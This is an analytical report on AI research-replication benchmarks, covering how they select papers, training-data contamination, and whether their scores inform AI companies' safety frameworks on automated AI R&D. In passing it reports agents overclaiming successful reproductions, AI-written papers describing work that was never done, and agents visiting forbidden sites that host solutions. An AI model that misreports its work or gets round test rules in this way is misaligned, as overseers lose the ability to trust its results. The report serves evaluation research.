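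The authors who agreed may also differ from the rest. An author with orderly records and working code has less to fear from such questions than one who can no longer explain a result. Willing authors, like those who answered Raff's emails, may write clearer papers. PaperBench's papers could therefore be somewhat easier to replicate than others that met the same criteria, even without the addendum.

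### What the 20 papers are about

ICML's own labels put four of the 20 papers under large language models. A fifth, *What Will My Model Forget?*, is also about language models, although ICML files it under "everything else" in deep learning. Going by their titles, the rest divide as follows:

- Four are about reinforcement learning.
- Four are about adapting vision models or testing them on unfamiliar images. One of these, *Robust CLIP*, is meant to protect models that handle both images and text, so one could count it as a sixth language paper.
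- Three are about statistical inference, which here means estimating unknown quantities from data or simulations.
- Two are about generative models.
- One is about choosing a small but useful set of training data.
- One is about neural networks that solve physics equations.

All five language papers seem to start from a model that someone else has trained. One prunes and tunes the model, another adds an adapter, a third examines how a training method makes a model less toxic, a fourth steers a model's output, and the fifth predicts what a model will forget after an update. None of the 20 titles suggests pre-training a large model. Some of the other papers, such as those on reinforcement learning, train networks from scratch, but the hardware rule limits these experiments to one machine.

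Language models therefore make up a quarter of the benchmark and, since every paper counts equally, a quarter of the score. With a random sample of 20, their true share among papers eligible under the rules could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

A sample this small will also miss some topics by chance. If a topic makes up 5% of the eligible papers, the probability that none of the 20 is about it is

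$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. So if some small topic is missing from PaperBench, the rules may have had nothing to do with it. The lack of large-scale pre-training is different, because the hardware rule would keep it out of a sample of any size.

### How RECLAIM gets from 3,414 papers to 100

Salunkhe and colleagues didn't need the authors' help, so they had no reason to filter by affiliation. They also drew on all kinds of accepted paper, and not just spotlights and orals. They narrowed the papers down in these steps:

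| Step | Papers left | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | 3,414 | Took NeurIPS 2025 papers with an arXiv entry |
| Sample | 1,000 | Drew papers at random |
| Verify | 687 | Kept papers whose released artifacts an agent could fully check |
| Exclude | 620 | Removed papers with no experiment or with something essential out of reach |
| Select for audit | 200 | Took equal numbers from the Run, Retrain and Reimplement groups, across several ranges of compute |
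| Audit and release | 100 | Removed papers that failed a human check or needed too much compute, and kept some as spares |

The first step removes papers with no usable arXiv entry in the collection, which were at least 35% of the 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted that year. The builders relied on arXiv because it supplies a paper's source text. There is no obvious reason papers without an entry would be much easier or harder to replicate, but nobody checked whether they are.

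The builders changed the mix more deliberately when they chose the 200 papers. They sorted the eligible papers into twelve categories, using three release groups and four ranges of compute, and took the papers with the lowest estimated compute first within each category. In four categories they took every eligible paper. But they took only 13 of the 148 Run papers that needed up to 8 H100-hours, and 13 of the 215 Retrain papers in the same range. Those 13 Retrain papers all had an estimate of zero hours, while the median for the 215 was one hour, so a typical paper in that category had no chance of being picked.

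Reweighting the scores corrects for this only if the selected papers resemble the others in their category. A paper that needs no graphics processor may be quite different from one that trains a network for several hours, even though both are in the lowest range.

During the audit, Salunkhe and colleagues also removed 15 of the 200 papers (7.5%) because they needed a paid or closed service. The team wanted to limit the cost of each attempt and measure it in processor time. The 200 papers weren't a random sample, so the share for the whole conference could be different, but the result suggests that such a rule excludes a modest number of papers. Most of the excluded papers are probably studies of commercial language models.

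The builders also looked for papers they might be rejecting by mistake. When a Reimplement paper seemed to depend on something unavailable, two AI agents separately searched for another way to get the result, and the builders rejected the paper only if both failed. This kept two papers from being rejected. The builders did not run this check on the 313 papers that the sorting agent couldn't fully verify.

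### What other builders keep and drop

Other builders have chosen different papers. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, uses 30 papers that analyse how language models behave. Its builders excluded papers whose main contribution is a new architecture or training algorithm, whereas several of PaperBench's papers propose new training methods. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), by UniPat AI, covers 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, where an agent may have to run a physics simulator instead of training a model.

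The table compares the main benchmarks. It also includes the ICML 2026 challenge, whose organisers didn't select papers at all.

| Benchmark | Where the papers come from | Main selection rules | What the rules remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | ICML 2024 spotlights and orals | A willing author, an experiment that fits on one machine, no closed models, no new human data | Most company papers, large training runs, theory, software |
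| RECLAIM | NeurIPS 2025 | An arXiv entry, public data, no paid services, at most 96 H100-hours | Work on private data, large experiments, studies of commercial models |
| CORE-Bench | CodeOcean, in three disciplines | Code that already works, runs in under 45 minutes and takes up less than 10 GB | Papers with broken or missing code, long experiments |
| *NatureBench* | Nature-family journals | A machine learning task at the paper's core, automatic scoring, at most 50 GB of data | Laboratory work, theory, hardware, papers that use machine learning only as a tool |
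| *ResearchGym* | Conferences with proceedings released after January 2025 | Public code, a modest graphics processor, no closed models, accessible data | Older papers, papers without code, large experiments |
| *FIRE-Bench* | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 and 2025 | An analysis of how language models behave | New architectures, training algorithms, benchmarks, theory |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | 44 venues across several sciences | A claim that an expert can reproduce with the available software, computing power and time | Most machine learning papers, claims that take too long to simulate |
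| ICML 2026 challenge | ICML 2026 | None, since participants choose | Papers that nobody picked, about two thirds of the conference |

PaperBench, RECLAIM and ResearchGym all avoid closed models and large experiments. An agent could therefore do well on all three without ever working with either, and averaging the scores wouldn't correct for this omission.

The ICML challenge shows that papers still get filtered when organisers such as Hugging Face set no selection rules, since participants had good reason to pick papers that took few resources to replicate. When a builder writes down its rules, readers can at least see which kinds of papers are missing.

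### Which rules could builders relax?

The affiliation rule looks like the easiest to relax. More than half of the authors Starace and colleagues contacted gave no help, so they needed about two requests for each paper they secured. They could have contacted company authors too and accepted more refusals. If only one company author in ten agreed, they would have needed about ten requests per paper, and they would have had to read each paper before contacting its author. That would be tedious, but it would take little time compared with the many tens of hours that went into each rubric.

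Builders could also create tasks without the authors' help. For *PAPERBENCHX*, an outside expert chooses the paper, writes the rubric, and builds a private solution that must run successfully from a clean start. Two other experts then review the task. This took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or about ten hours per task. Much of the time saved compared with PaperBench probably comes from the tasks' smaller scope. Each task covers one key experiment, and the median task has 38 graded requirements, compared with a median of 192 for PaperBench's papers.

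Unlike an author's approval, the expert's solution also shows that somebody can complete the task with the tools and time provided. Starace and colleagues had no such proof for their tasks.

But an outside expert can't clear up a paper's ambiguities as reliably as its author, and the paper authors who worked with PaperBench also gave its builders additional materials. A reasonable compromise would be to keep author approval for most papers, have outside experts prepare a few company papers, and report the two sets of scores separately.

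Relaxing the rule on closed models would cost some money, but the larger problem is that a company may withdraw the model a result depends on. Builders could let agents use a similar open model instead, as the ICML challenge did. This would work if agents were graded only on whether one method beats another, but it would work badly for RECLAIM. There, 62 of the 100 targets are specific numbers that the agent must match closely, and a different model would usually give a different number.

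Builders can also keep a closed dependency and accept that fewer people can check the task. *PAPERBENCHX* has released 12 sample tasks, three of which need commercially licensed software. It published the instructions and scoring details for those three but not the software, so anyone without a licence can read the tasks but can't run them.

The rule on human data is harder to drop. Builders could supply the responses the original researchers collected, but the agent would then only have to analyse them. To test whether an agent can collect good data, builders would need new participants for every attempt. Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each paper in their main experiment, so a single paper with a user study would have required 18 rounds of recruitment.

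Software papers might be easier to include. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild entire programs and can compare their version with a working copy at any time. A similar test could check whether an agent's version of a training library gives the right outputs and runs fast enough. Ease of use for other researchers is often the main reason for writing such a library, but it would be much harder to grade.

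## Do agents already know the published answers?

Agents can score higher without being any better at research if the model already learned a task's solution in training, a problem called contamination. Benchmark builders have tried blocking websites, using newer papers and hiding part of the answer, and one team has used papers that weren't public yet.

### How a solution gets into the training data

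Most papers are also on arXiv, and many authors put their code on GitHub. Later papers describe the method again when they compare other methods with it, and other people reimplement popular methods. Replication projects also publish code and results. The ICML 2026 challenge left thousands of public logbooks, so anyone who builds a benchmark from the papers it covered should assume that later models have trained on some of the answers.

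How much it matters that an agent remembers a paper's code or results depends on the task. RECLAIM gives the agent the target number anyway, and the judge checks for the run that produced it. CORE-Bench supplies the authors' code, so a model gains little by remembering it. A model that remembered the results, though, might answer some questions without running anything. Memory matters more in PaperBench, which withholds the code and gives roughly half the credit for writing it. An agent that remembers the authors' code can write out parts of it without working from the paper.

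A small amount of contamination can distort a score noticeably. If a model remembers the solutions to a share $m$ of the tasks and succeeds on those at a rate $r$, and it succeeds on the rest at its honest rate $p$, its score is

$$s = mr + (1 - m)p$$

If a model succeeds on 20% of the tasks whose published answers it doesn't remember and 60% of those whose answers it does, and it remembers the answers to a quarter of all the tasks, it will score 30% overall, which overstates its real ability by half.

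The headline scores of PaperBench, CORE-Bench and RECLAIM don't distinguish answers an agent remembered from answers it worked out, so $m$ and $r$ are unknown. Kim and colleagues came close to testing this by withholding the paper, and GPT-4o could often still write one missing function. The surrounding code probably helped, but a model that remembered the original function would also have done well.

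MirrorCode, whose tasks are to rebuild open-source programs, provides some evidence. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, according to MirrorCode's developers, their first tests suggest memory didn't dominate the results, but they can't rule out that it contributed. Memory could matter more or less for research papers. Most papers' code has fewer copies online than widely used programs do, but an agent that remembers a paper's few key lines of code has already solved much of the task.

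### Blocking websites

PaperBench's agents can browse the web, so an agent could also download the authors' code. Starace and colleagues listed forbidden sites for each paper, covering the authors' repository and any other replications they found online. After a run, a program searches the agent's logs for the forbidden addresses, and a person reviews any matches. They found 10 violations in 646 runs, or about 1.5%, and gave those runs a score of zero.

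Scoring the ten runs with violations as zero could hardly have changed the results. Even if all ten would otherwise have scored 20%, this lowered the average by only about 0.3 points.

However, the count covers only listed addresses that appeared in the logs. An agent could find the same code in somebody's copy of the repository without triggering the check. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports a similar warning from Epoch AI that agents with web access may find a test's original dataset or pages that republish parts of a problem. The lists also need updating as people publish more replications.

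OpenAI's later tests without browsing were less realistic, since researchers look things up all the time, but they stopped the agent from finding the solution online. Blocking a site or removing internet access doesn't change what the model learned in training.

### When does a paper stop being new?

ICML 2024 took place in July 2024. Starace and colleagues thought contamination was unlikely to affect the models of early 2025. This seems right for o1, because OpenAI says the model's training data ends in October 2023. At most, o1 could have seen papers that were already online as preprints by then.

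The same reasoning doesn't work for newer models. OpenAI gives September 2024 as the knowledge cut-off for GPT-5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both could have been trained on all 20 papers and much of the released code. Memory is now one possible reason for the rise in PaperBench scores, though the dates alone don't show that either model was trained on this material or that it helped.

Using new papers each year helps less than one might expect, because papers are already fairly old when they become tasks. An author who posts a paper when submitting it to ICML 2027 makes it public six months before the conference. Building the benchmark takes more time, and RECLAIM came out nine months after the conference where its papers appeared. By then, a company may have trained a new model on the papers.

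Switching to new papers each year also makes it harder to measure progress. If agents score higher on next year's papers, those papers may just be easier. To compare an old model with a new one fairly, builders would have to run both on papers newer than either model's training data, which means paying to test old models again every year.

Another option is to keep some tasks private. Starace and colleagues have a held-out set for internal use. This prevents developers from tuning their agents to those tasks and keeps the rubrics out of training data. But if the papers are public, a model can still learn about the methods from them during training.

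A third of the papers in RECLAIM have no released code. Choosing such papers means a model can't have memorized the original code, which would be the most useful thing for it to remember, but someone else may have published their own implementation. Papers without released code are also a minority, so a benchmark made only of them would be less representative.

### Hiding the answer

Some builders accept that the paper is public and withhold the part they want the agent to find. *EXP-Bench*, by Kon and colleagues, has 461 tasks from 51 papers. The agent gets a research question and incomplete code, but not the paper, and has to design the experiment, run it and draw a conclusion. In 2025, agents sometimes scored 20% to 35% on one part of the work, such as the design, but only 0.5% of their attempts produced a complete experiment that ran and was correct.

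In FIRE-Bench, the agent gets only a broad question from each study and must rediscover what the researchers found. The best agents scored below 50 out of 100 on F1, which falls when an agent misses findings or reports unsupported ones.

*ResearchGym* takes five papers that were orals or spotlights at ICML, ICLR or ACL and withholds each paper's new method from the agent. The agent gets the datasets, the scoring code and the older methods, and has to invent a method that beats the older ones. It succeeded in one of 15 runs. Any method that scores well counts, so the agent doesn't have to guess the authors' idea.

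These designs stop an agent from reading the answer during the test, but a model that trained on the paper may recognise the question. Memory could help more here than in ordinary replication, because the agent is supposed to find the result it remembers. An agent that already knew a finding in FIRE-Bench could skip the search and run a small experiment to confirm it. The low scores suggest the agents had little success with this. As scores rise, builders will need to check whether agents do equally well on papers published after their training cut-offs.

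### One missing figure

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Replica, a much larger set of tasks made at the company Inherent. Each of its 310 tasks removes one results figure from one of 100 well-known papers. The agent gets the rest of the paper and has to run an experiment that recreates the figure. It has 60 minutes, internet access and a seventh of an Nvidia H200 processor. If the original experiment is too big, the agent should run a faithful smaller version.

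A language model finds the figures and blanks them out, so new tasks need little human work beyond a final inspection. The judge, GPT-5.5, compares the agent's figure with the original. It also grades how well the agent's figure supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent cheated.

Removing the figure hides fairly little, because an agent can often learn from the surrounding text which method won, and an agent with internet access might find the complete paper. The team chose well-known papers, some from as early as 1990, so that human experts could rate the attempts more easily. These are also the papers a model is most likely to have memorized.

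Falck and colleagues use the tasks to both train and test agents. They trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 242 tasks from machine learning papers and kept 68 tasks from papers on AI for science as a separate test. Faraday can use GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, to write code. By the company's own figures, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. Its average score on the science tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

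The most useful comparison for ruling out contamination is between Faraday and Qwen3.6-27B, the model it was trained from. Both ran in the same scaffold, with GPT-5.5 available to write code. Faraday's training started from Qwen, so anything Qwen had already learned about the science papers can't explain why Faraday did better on them. The improvement probably came from the training.

The quality of Faraday's replications is harder to assess, because the judge is the same model that Faraday uses for coding and may share its blind spots. The team also collected 117 rankings from 20 people who have PhDs or are working towards them, and reports that these experts preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had rated it higher. That supports the judge's verdict in those cases, but the cases where the judge rated another agent higher matter just as much.

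### Finding a better way to train a model

Some tests require agents to improve a training method instead of reproducing a particular paper's result. The best-known public example is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counts four records between late 2025 and early 2026 credited to an AI agent alongside a person. It considers the agents' contributions relatively shallow so far and discusses how public code and research papers contaminate such tasks.

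The company Prime Intellect ran a related test in which agents tried to reduce the number of training steps. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. The latest claimed record on the public leaderboard was 2,600 steps. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the record holders' code.

Most of the agents' successful changes were to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. For example, the agents kept the learning rate high for longer and averaged the weights near the end. They found no fundamentally new method, and their changes resembled ones in the existing literature.

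Contamination is hard even to define for research tasks, because human researchers also succeed by combining ideas they have read about, and nobody would call that cheating. Prior reading becomes a problem when the agent remembers the task's particular solution, because then it doesn't have to work out which ideas will combine well. The public record also contains mostly ideas that worked, so even general reading spares an agent many dead ends.

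In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tried to reduce this problem by using a recently published training method as the target. Agents had 3,000 GPU-hours to match it, about 31 times RECLAIM's largest allowance if the processors were comparable. Press reports say that the best agent achieved about 35% of the method's gains. This kind of score is

$$\text{share of gains} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{agent's error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{published method's error}}$$

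Suppose that the published method reduces a model's error from 3.00 to 2.80. An agent that achieved 35% of this gain would reduce the error to 2.93. That is a real improvement, and the agent might have found it by a different method. But the score also depends on the baseline, since a badly tuned baseline leaves easy gains unrelated to the published idea.

Epoch AI (2026) addresses the broader question of whether AI can automate AI research in a post subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The second half of that subtitle fits the results of RECLAIM, where agents claimed far more successful reproductions than the judge confirmed.

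### Questions from unpublished papers

The surest way to keep an agent from already knowing the answer is to use an unpublished paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent works on the paper's main research question, and the paper's authors then review its work as they would a conference submission.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about the personas a language model can take on and how well people can control them. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data its predictions are based on. The team wrote the question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches.

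Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on calls to Claude, further credit for graphics processors, and full web access. The authors rejected both of the resulting papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
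| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every software problem themselves, apart from a bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

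The agents then gave up on those ideas too early. On the personas question, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the TabPFN question, the agent tested a few possible warning signals from inside the model. When they didn't work, it concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer called this a huge leap.

More money might not have helped, since the agents had spent only $1,130 and $1,235 when they finished, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although they needed to change the experiment.

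### What replication leaves out

These results suggest that a published answer helps an agent even if the model has never seen the paper. In a replication task, the agent knows the method worked for somebody, so if its version shows no effect, it has good reason to look for a mistake. An agent working on an open question can't tell from a failed test whether the idea is bad or the test was too small. The agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly took a failed small test as evidence against the idea.

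In a replication task, the agent can also tell roughly when it has finished by comparing its results with the paper's. In the shadow evaluations, agents had to decide for themselves whether they had enough evidence for a good paper, and they did this poorly. A high replication score would therefore not show whether an agent knows when to stop, even if contamination had no effect on the score.

### How much can two papers show?

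As a measure of how often agents succeed, two rejections tell us very little. If an agent has a chance $p$ of producing an acceptable paper, and the attempts are independent, it will fail twice with probability

$$(1 - p)^2$$

An agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in two attempts 25% of the time, and one that succeeded 75% of the time would do so about 6% of the time. Before the experiments, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. At that rate, two rejections would happen about half the time.

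The reviews and logs are more informative than the count. Neither paper was close to acceptance, and similar mistakes occurred in both runs. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex and saw nearly all the same mistakes, so a fault in OpenClaw probably doesn't fully explain them. But the repeat used the same question, so it adds no evidence about other kinds of research.

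The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will soon automate its own development. They recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them and would like opponents on the core team next time. Having other experts grade the agents' papers without knowing who wrote them, mixed in with human papers on the same question, would also help.

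Newer models have had trouble with open-ended work in other sciences. Inc. Russia reports a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote papers on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements set by the people who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a scientific honesty check, usually because they described work the agent hadn't done.

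Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant dishonesty about results in their agents' logs. The two teams used different models and standards, so the difference is hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge in the Carnegie Mellon test, in which it ranked first. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

More shadow evaluations would help settle whether agents already know the published answers, and the team plans to run them with newer models. Each one needs authors who will share an unpublished question and spend days reviewing the result. The team also can't reuse a question for long. The personas paper, for example, has already come out, so the next models may train on it.

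## What do replication scores say about work inside AI companies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a written policy for what the company will do as its models gain dangerous abilities. Starace and colleagues suggested PaperBench as a measure of "model autonomy" in OpenAI's framework, "autonomous capabilities" in Anthropic's, and machine learning R&D in Google DeepMind's. They argued that a model with a high score would have some real ability to do open-ended research. That may be true, but they didn't test it, and they called PaperBench only one part of a broader set of evaluations.

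### How companies have used the scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists PaperBench as one of six in-house tests of whether a model could help to improve AI itself. Two of the others cover general software engineering, one uses Kaggle competitions, and two come from OpenAI's own work. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it had dropped the two software engineering tests from this group but kept PaperBench.

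OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is the standard of a capable mid-career research engineer. No model had reached that level by March 2026, when OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching it.

The two tests from OpenAI's own work are a useful contrast with PaperBench. One, OpenAI PRs, uses pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. OpenAI takes an employee's change, restores the code to its earlier state, and gives the agent a written description of what to change. The agent succeeds if its code passes hidden unit tests.

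The other test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, has 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs. The agent gets the code and the records of the runs and has to explain what went wrong. The cause might be a subtle bug or something that made a model unexpectedly worse.

Nobody had to write this work up for a conference, so peer review and page limits didn't filter it, but it was selected in other ways. The pull requests include only changes that a unit test can check and that somebody at OpenAI had already decided were worth making. The 20 problems are all ones that a team eventually solved. Outsiders also can't inspect these tasks, though they can inspect PaperBench's.

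Anthropic cites reproduction results more cautiously in *When AI builds itself*. It notes that AI systems have saturated CORE-Bench and calls reproducing research a prerequisite for original research. But it argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring that requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

### Why the skills should carry over

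An agent that replicates a paper has to read about a method, write the program, fix what breaks and run the experiments. Company researchers also do this work, sometimes for the same methods. For example, a team that reads about a promising optimizer has to build it into the company's own code to test whether it helps.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI divides AI research into six phases from an Epoch AI taxonomy: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. Replicating a paper from scratch mainly tests the building and running phases, along with some analysis.

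OpenAI also classified the text that its researchers' coding agents produced. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. So replication tests cover much of what agents do at OpenAI. But the amount of text is a poor measure of importance, since a two-sentence decision to abandon a project may matter more than a month of coding.

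Replication scores are probably most informative about company work that has a clear measure of success. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of making existing AI systems faster and more efficient, a task for which companies have already used agents productively. An agent can measure whether a program runs faster, much as it can check a replication result against a published figure.

An agent's mistakes on replication tasks may carry over to work inside an AI company even more reliably than its score. If it stops early or falsely claims success, it will probably do the same on the company's experiments.

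### What a paper settles in advance

A paper supplies the question, the method and usually the expected result. Company researchers have to choose among ideas that may all fail, whereas most papers that pass peer review report ideas that worked. Company researchers also have to change large shared programs without breaking anyone else's work, but PaperBench's agents write their own repository from scratch, and the benchmark's builders excluded papers that mainly introduce software.

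Some company experiments need thousands of processors, more than any benchmark's compute budget allows. Others use the company's unreleased models, and the rules on closed models and commercial authors exclude most papers about those models. Company researchers also have to act on ambiguous results, while reviewers prefer papers with clear claims and benchmark builders prefer results they can grade.

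A replication task is also over once the agent has submitted its work, but in a company somebody still has to review the code and decide what to do with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest steps limit how much the whole process can speed up. If agents do a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

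$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose that building and running experiments takes half of a project's time, and that agents do this half ten times as fast. The project then goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agents did their half instantly, it would go only twice as fast. A replication score might be some evidence about $s$, the speedup on this work, but it is no evidence about $f$, the fraction of the project's time that the work takes.

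Anthropic's own estimate of its speedup is consistent with this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. However, a speedup below twofold could have many other causes, including agents that need a lot of correction.

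### Three models on both kinds of test

The best way to settle the argument would be to test many models on both papers and company tasks, then check whether the scores agree. Nobody appears to have published such a correlation. The closest evidence is in the system cards of December 2025, where OpenAI compares three of its models on both kinds of test:

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
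|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, ten papers | Second | Third, by one point | First |
| OpenAI PRs | Third | Joint first | Joint first |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | About level for first, at 8% | Third | About level for first |

The rank correlation between the three models' scores on PaperBench and OpenAI PRs is zero. GPT-5.2 Thinking came last on PaperBench, which tests paper replication, and tied for first on OpenAI PRs, which tests code changes. The PaperBench ranking agrees better with the ranking on the Q&A test. But these results can't show whether replication scores predict performance on work inside AI companies, because there are only three models, one of the gaps is a single percentage point, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.2-Codex on PaperBench at a higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

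Adding older models would make the correlation look stronger without making it much more informative. GPT-5 explained 2% of the Q&A problems in August 2025, compared with 8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and PaperBench scores rose over the same months. Any two abilities that improve with each new model will be correlated, even if they have no more specific connection. Comparing models of similar age and general ability would be more useful, because it would show whether the better replicators also do better on company tasks.

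GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 8% on the Q&A, which means it explained an average of 1.6 of the 20 problems per pass, although it had the highest PaperBench score of any OpenAI model when it came out. The problems were unusually hard, since each had taken a team of experts more than a day, so an agent could fail nearly all of them and still be good at everyday debugging.

OpenAI's staff say that coding agents now excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal and involves newer models than the three in the table, but it shows why a test made only of a company's worst problems can also mislead.

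### Measuring the work itself

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published measures based on their researchers' daily use of agents. These measures are much closer to the work inside AI companies than any benchmark is, but both companies were reporting on themselves.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Agents' success rates had generally risen since January. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

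Humans also had to help the agents at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But in the trial by Nadgir and colleagues, the agent did all the work after the start in 19 of 25 sessions. The tasks in that trial were shorter, and each also came with public code and a specific result to reproduce.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. This is sensible, because a success rate requires clear successes and failures. But it removes the ambiguous work, which is also the work we learn least about from replication tests.

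Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this figure on internal records, including Slack messages, and used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

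These dates allow a rough comparison with CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% on the benchmark's hardest tasks in December 2025, yet two months later Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. So an agent could rerun released code almost perfectly and still lead very little research. The 95% score also left the benchmark almost no room to measure whatever improved between February and August.

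Some of that improvement may not have come from better models. Researchers need time to learn what they can safely hand over, so AI's share of the work could rise even if the model stayed the same. The share also depends on how the company divides up the work. Suppose AI leads one of 100 tasks, and researchers then have it do 34 small extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, and people are doing as much as before. Anthropic's measure may handle such cases better than a simple count would, but they complicate any measure of AI's share of work.

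Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't easily solve this problem. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR cites its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

### How one score can mislead both ways

A replication score can understate how well an agent would do at one company job and overstate how well it would do at another. Suppose a company has two jobs for an agent. In the first, an engineer has picked a published method and wants the agent to test it in the company's code. In the second, the agent has to find a change worth making to the next large model. The table gives invented chances of success at each step, assuming the steps are independent.

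| Step | Replication task | Assigned experiment | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a promising idea | Already done | Already done | 30% |
| Get the missing details | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Write and run the code | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge whether the change is worth adopting | Not required | Engineer does this | 50% |
| Whole job | 40% | 76% | 11% |

The agent is equally good at writing and running code in all three columns. It fails more often at replication than at the assigned experiment because the paper leaves out details, whereas the company's engineer can tell it what she wants. It does far worse in the open search because nobody has picked the idea and nobody will judge the result. The 40% replication score therefore understates how useful the agent is to the company for assigned experiments and overstates how useful it is for open search.

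Both errors arise because researchers write papers for outsiders, after the work is finished. An outsider can't look up what the authors left out, but also doesn't have to make the choices they made along the way.

The replication score can also rise without any change in the agent. If the benchmark's builders added clarifications that raised the agent's chance of getting the details from 50% to 95%, the score would rise from 40% to 76%. That would make it a good estimate for the assigned experiment but an even worse one for the open search.

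In RECLAIM's LayerNorm Scaling task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed even though the method's benefit had almost disappeared in its runs. After a pass like this, a company would still have to judge whether the method was worth more computing time.

### When a score should affect a safety decision

A safety decision usually depends on whether a model has crossed some threshold, such as OpenAI's threshold based on a mid-career research engineer. A replication score helps only if models on either side of the threshold tend to get different scores.

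Suppose that a model above the threshold has a 90% chance of scoring over some cutoff, and a model below it has a 30% chance. A high score then makes it three times as likely, in terms of odds, that the model is above the threshold. A low score multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.3} = \frac{1}{7}$$

which is quite reassuring. But suppose that gaps in the papers cut the capable model's chance of a high score to 50%. A low score now multiplies the odds by only about 0.7, so it is hardly reassuring at all. If clean tasks instead raise the weaker model's chance to 70%, a high score multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and is little cause for alarm.

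Capable researchers can score low on replication tasks. In PaperBench, the best of three expert attempts at each paper averaged 41.4%, so a score of 40% doesn't show that a model is worse than a research engineer. A company that wants to rule out that level of ability in a model needs scores from its own engineers on the same papers, with the same time and tools.

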